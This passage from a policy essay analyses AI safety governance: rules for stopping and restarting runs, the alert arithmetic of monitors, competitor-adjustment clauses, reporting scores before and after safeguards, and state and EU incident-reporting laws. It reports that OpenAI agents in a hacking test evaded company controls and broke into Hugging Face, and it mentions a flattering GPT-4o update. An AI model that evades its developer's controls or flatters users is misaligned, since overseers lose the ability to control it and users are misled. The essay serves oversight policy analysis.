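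Under the 30-minute rule, the staff who let the ExploitGym run continue after the June 27 alert would have had to show that the alert was false. They might still have let the run continue by counting any alert from a hacking test as false, since hacking was expected. OpenAI's August posts don't define "false positive" precisely enough to rule this out.

A rule for stopping a run is also of limited use without one for restarting it, as OpenAI's quick restart in July showed. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart, but it doesn't name the people or their jobs, so outsiders can't tell whether the person who approves a restart is also responsible for finishing the research on time. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains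 that this group advises the company's leadership on whether a model is safe enough to release.

OpenAI has accepted training delays and extra computing use under its new approach. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back a larger run until August 28, when it judged that its new security requirements were in place. It estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, which will give some future manager a reason to monitor less.

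Critics doubt that the monitoring will work. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the European think tank CEP, Küsters argues that finding a warning in one transcript afterwards is much easier than raising a useful alarm among millions of runs. Suppose monitors watch a million runs, of which 100 go out of bounds. If they catch 95 and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest, they raise about 1,000 false alarms. Reviewing each alert for 30 minutes would take nearly 550 hours.

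A second stage could fix this. If it removed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, staff would receive about 100 alerts, 90 of them real. OpenAI's design follows this principle, but outsiders can't judge whether it works this well unless OpenAI publishes its error rates. Küsters also takes the July incident as evidence that the monitoring had failed, but OpenAI later said the monitors were not running on those tests, which weakens that argument.

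Another doubt, raised in Fortune (2026), is that AI monitors might be unreliable, since the outside investigators' AI helpers often were. But reconstructing what hundreds of agents did over several days is harder than noticing that one of them is attacking another company, so AI that is unreliable at the first task could still be decent at the second.

### When rivals have weaker safeguards

Some companies' policies allow them to lower their standards in response to what competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. According to The Decoder, the clause applies when a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that adjusting OpenAI's requirements doesn't increase overall risk. OpenAI also said it would confirm that the danger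 had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The reasoning is that a refusal does little good if the user can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. That may be true in a particular case, but several companies can reason this way in turn. Suppose a rival's model has no safeguards and can help with 90 of 100 kinds of attack. A second company, whose model can help with those 90 and five more, removes its safeguards because doing so adds only five. A third company, whose model can help with all 100, then removes its safeguards for the same reason. If the rival later adds safeguards, the other two models still have none. A safer clause would restore the old requirement once the rival had fixed the problem.

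In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if it could not make more capable models safe enough. Anthropic argues in its revised Responsible Scaling Policy that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Time magazine reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if it both considered itself the leader of the AI race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe.

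Under that narrower promise, a company in second place could continue despite the same risk. This is close to what the 2013 race model predicts for a team that sees a rival nearby. Anthropic's argument is strongest if the alternative to its model is a worse one from somebody else and a pause would be long. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a leading company can stop some training for a short time, but it is weak evidence about a long pause, especially since OpenAI's models had just caused an incident.

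### Scores before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025), a proposal from the research organization FAR.AI, recommends that companies report a model's dangerous abilities before adding safeguards and then test whether the safeguards work. According to the proposal, in 2025 only OpenAI's report on its o1 model gave good information on both. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude that rarely refused but had not reported the matching results with safeguards, while Google's Gemini 1.5 report included only results with safeguards.

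They tested the idea on four models, using multiple-choice questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
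| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

With safeguards on, o1 and Gemini look similar, but o1 has more knowledge, which matters if someone steals its weights or gets past its refusals. GPT-4o has nearly the same knowledge as o1 but much weaker safeguards. Readers need both columns to see both differences.

The chemistry scores are only a stand-in for testing the models without safeguards, because Bowen and colleagues did not have access to those versions. They chose their risk thresholds, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, only as illustrations. They want government AI security institutes to have access to the models without safeguards, under strict security, so that officials can check what companies report.

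Two scores for each model would solve much of the labelling problem with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They would not have revealed that Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its feedback platforms, which the company itself didn't know. To reveal that, a report would also need to list every way to access the model and which safeguards run on each.

### State and European laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a single incident of certain kinds could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must therefore give a public reason for a change like Anthropic's in February, but not for turning off one classifier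 if the framework stays the same.

SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must also give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, and they may not retaliate against protected whistleblowers. The law doesn't require an independent audit.

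Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It isn't clear whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies. Most of the law's definition requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents got round its controls during a test designed to elicit hacking, not escape. But lawyers could dispute whether the agents used deception and how much the episode increased the risk of catastrophe.

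The incident better fits OpenAI's own definition of loss of control, which includes "evading the controls of a model developer or user." That definition appears in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, partly to show how its practices meet the Californian law. An event can therefore match a risk in the company's framework without clearly triggering the state's reporting duty.

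The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar (2026) complained that one break-in from April had gone undetected for roughly three months. He also asked whether Anthropic had found every incident, and Anthropic had initially missed some. A company that keeps poor logs may have fewer incidents to report than one that monitors carefully, so a reporting law needs to require monitoring too.

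New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could find a bypass that the company had missed, but only if the auditor tests the systems instead of just reading the framework.

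The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories promise to adopt a safety framework, report on each model, get outside evaluations in many cases, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. They also promise to report serious incidents by a deadline that depends on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

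Küsters thinks the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting duty. The act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the model that did most of the damage was never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the duty may apply if that model was already on the European market. Küsters contrasts this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The comparison is a good one because companies run many of their most dangerous tests before release.

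Three federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) has proposed a rule that comes closer to covering bypasses. Under its *Advanced AI Framework*, a developer would have to publish a system card when it releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability. The rule would apply only to models released for general access, so it would probably not have covered the feedback platforms, whose users worked for vendors. The proposal's six-monthly risk reports would cover all models that a developer serves externally, as long as the developer keeps track of every way outsiders can reach them.

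### What current rules would have forced

The table applies current laws and published company rules to six earlier decisions. "Unclear" means that the public record doesn't settle the answer.

| Case | Written reason | Independent approval | Time limit | Substitute protection | Outside notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's disabled and delayed braking | No | No | No | No | Only after a crash |
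| OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update | No | No | No | No | Company promise to note known limitations |
| OpenAI's July hacking tests | Unclear | Unclear; approver not named | No public rule | Yes, monitoring under company rules | Unclear |
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | No public rule | Partly; company asks for explicit limits in prompts | Unclear |
| AISI's hacking tests | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
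| Anthropic's feedback platforms | Unclear | Unclear | No public rule | Non-binding plan to vet partners | Unclear |

Most entries in the GPT-4o row are "no" because the state laws concern catastrophes and don't cover flattery that harms one user at a time. AISI is a government tester, so developers' duties don't determine what it must do. For the feedback platforms, SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Anthropic says it had not considered the platforms when it wrote its February report.

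The rules are weakest on time limits. A 30-day expiry on Anthropic's software flag would have turned the classifiers back on or required somebody to renew the exemption about eleven times. An automatic expiry works even if everyone forgets the bypass exists, unlike a requirement to write down a reason. The FAA already asked for a brief written report when staff inhibited the warning at Guam.

### Secrecy, delay and large firms

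A public list of disabled safeguards would help attackers. If Anthropic had announced in February that workers on its feedback platforms could use models without biological classifiers, someone seeking a weapon might have applied for a job there. The company could instead notify a regulator confidentially and tell the public after fixing the problem. Anthropic's proposal would exempt incident reports from public records laws and let companies redact published documents if they note what kind of material they removed.

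But secrecy can also protect a company from awkward questions. Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the three incidents, and he replied that no outsider could test the claim while the company withheld the logs. One compromise is to let outsiders examine confidential records on site. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes such a trial with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, including rules for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing findings. The trial is more useful if the assessors can choose which logs to examine.

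Delay is a more serious objection for safety tests than for product launches. If an approval takes two weeks, both the company and network defenders learn two weeks later that its model can break into hardened networks. Approving a list of test set-ups in advance would avoid most of the wait. A sealed test with full monitoring could start at once, while one with open internet access would need a fresh review. Some of Irregular's customers would still wait longer than usual for the results of riskier tests.

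Large companies can also benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Anthropic's proposal reduces this problem by covering only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. But a small contractor may also handle a dangerous model with its safeguards off, as Irregular did, so the proposal would make such contractors meet security standards that match their access. This seems fairer than giving them all the duties of a large developer.

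Companies could also gain influence over the people who check them. An auditor who depends on a developer for work has a reason to be lenient, and a developer can choose the least demanding auditor. Anthropic suggests that regulators rate evaluators, assign the best ones to companies at random and pay them from a common fund. It also suggests letting evaluators publish their criticisms without the company's permission, as long as they leave out confidential information. METR lacked that freedom in August, when Anthropic could have vetoed its review.
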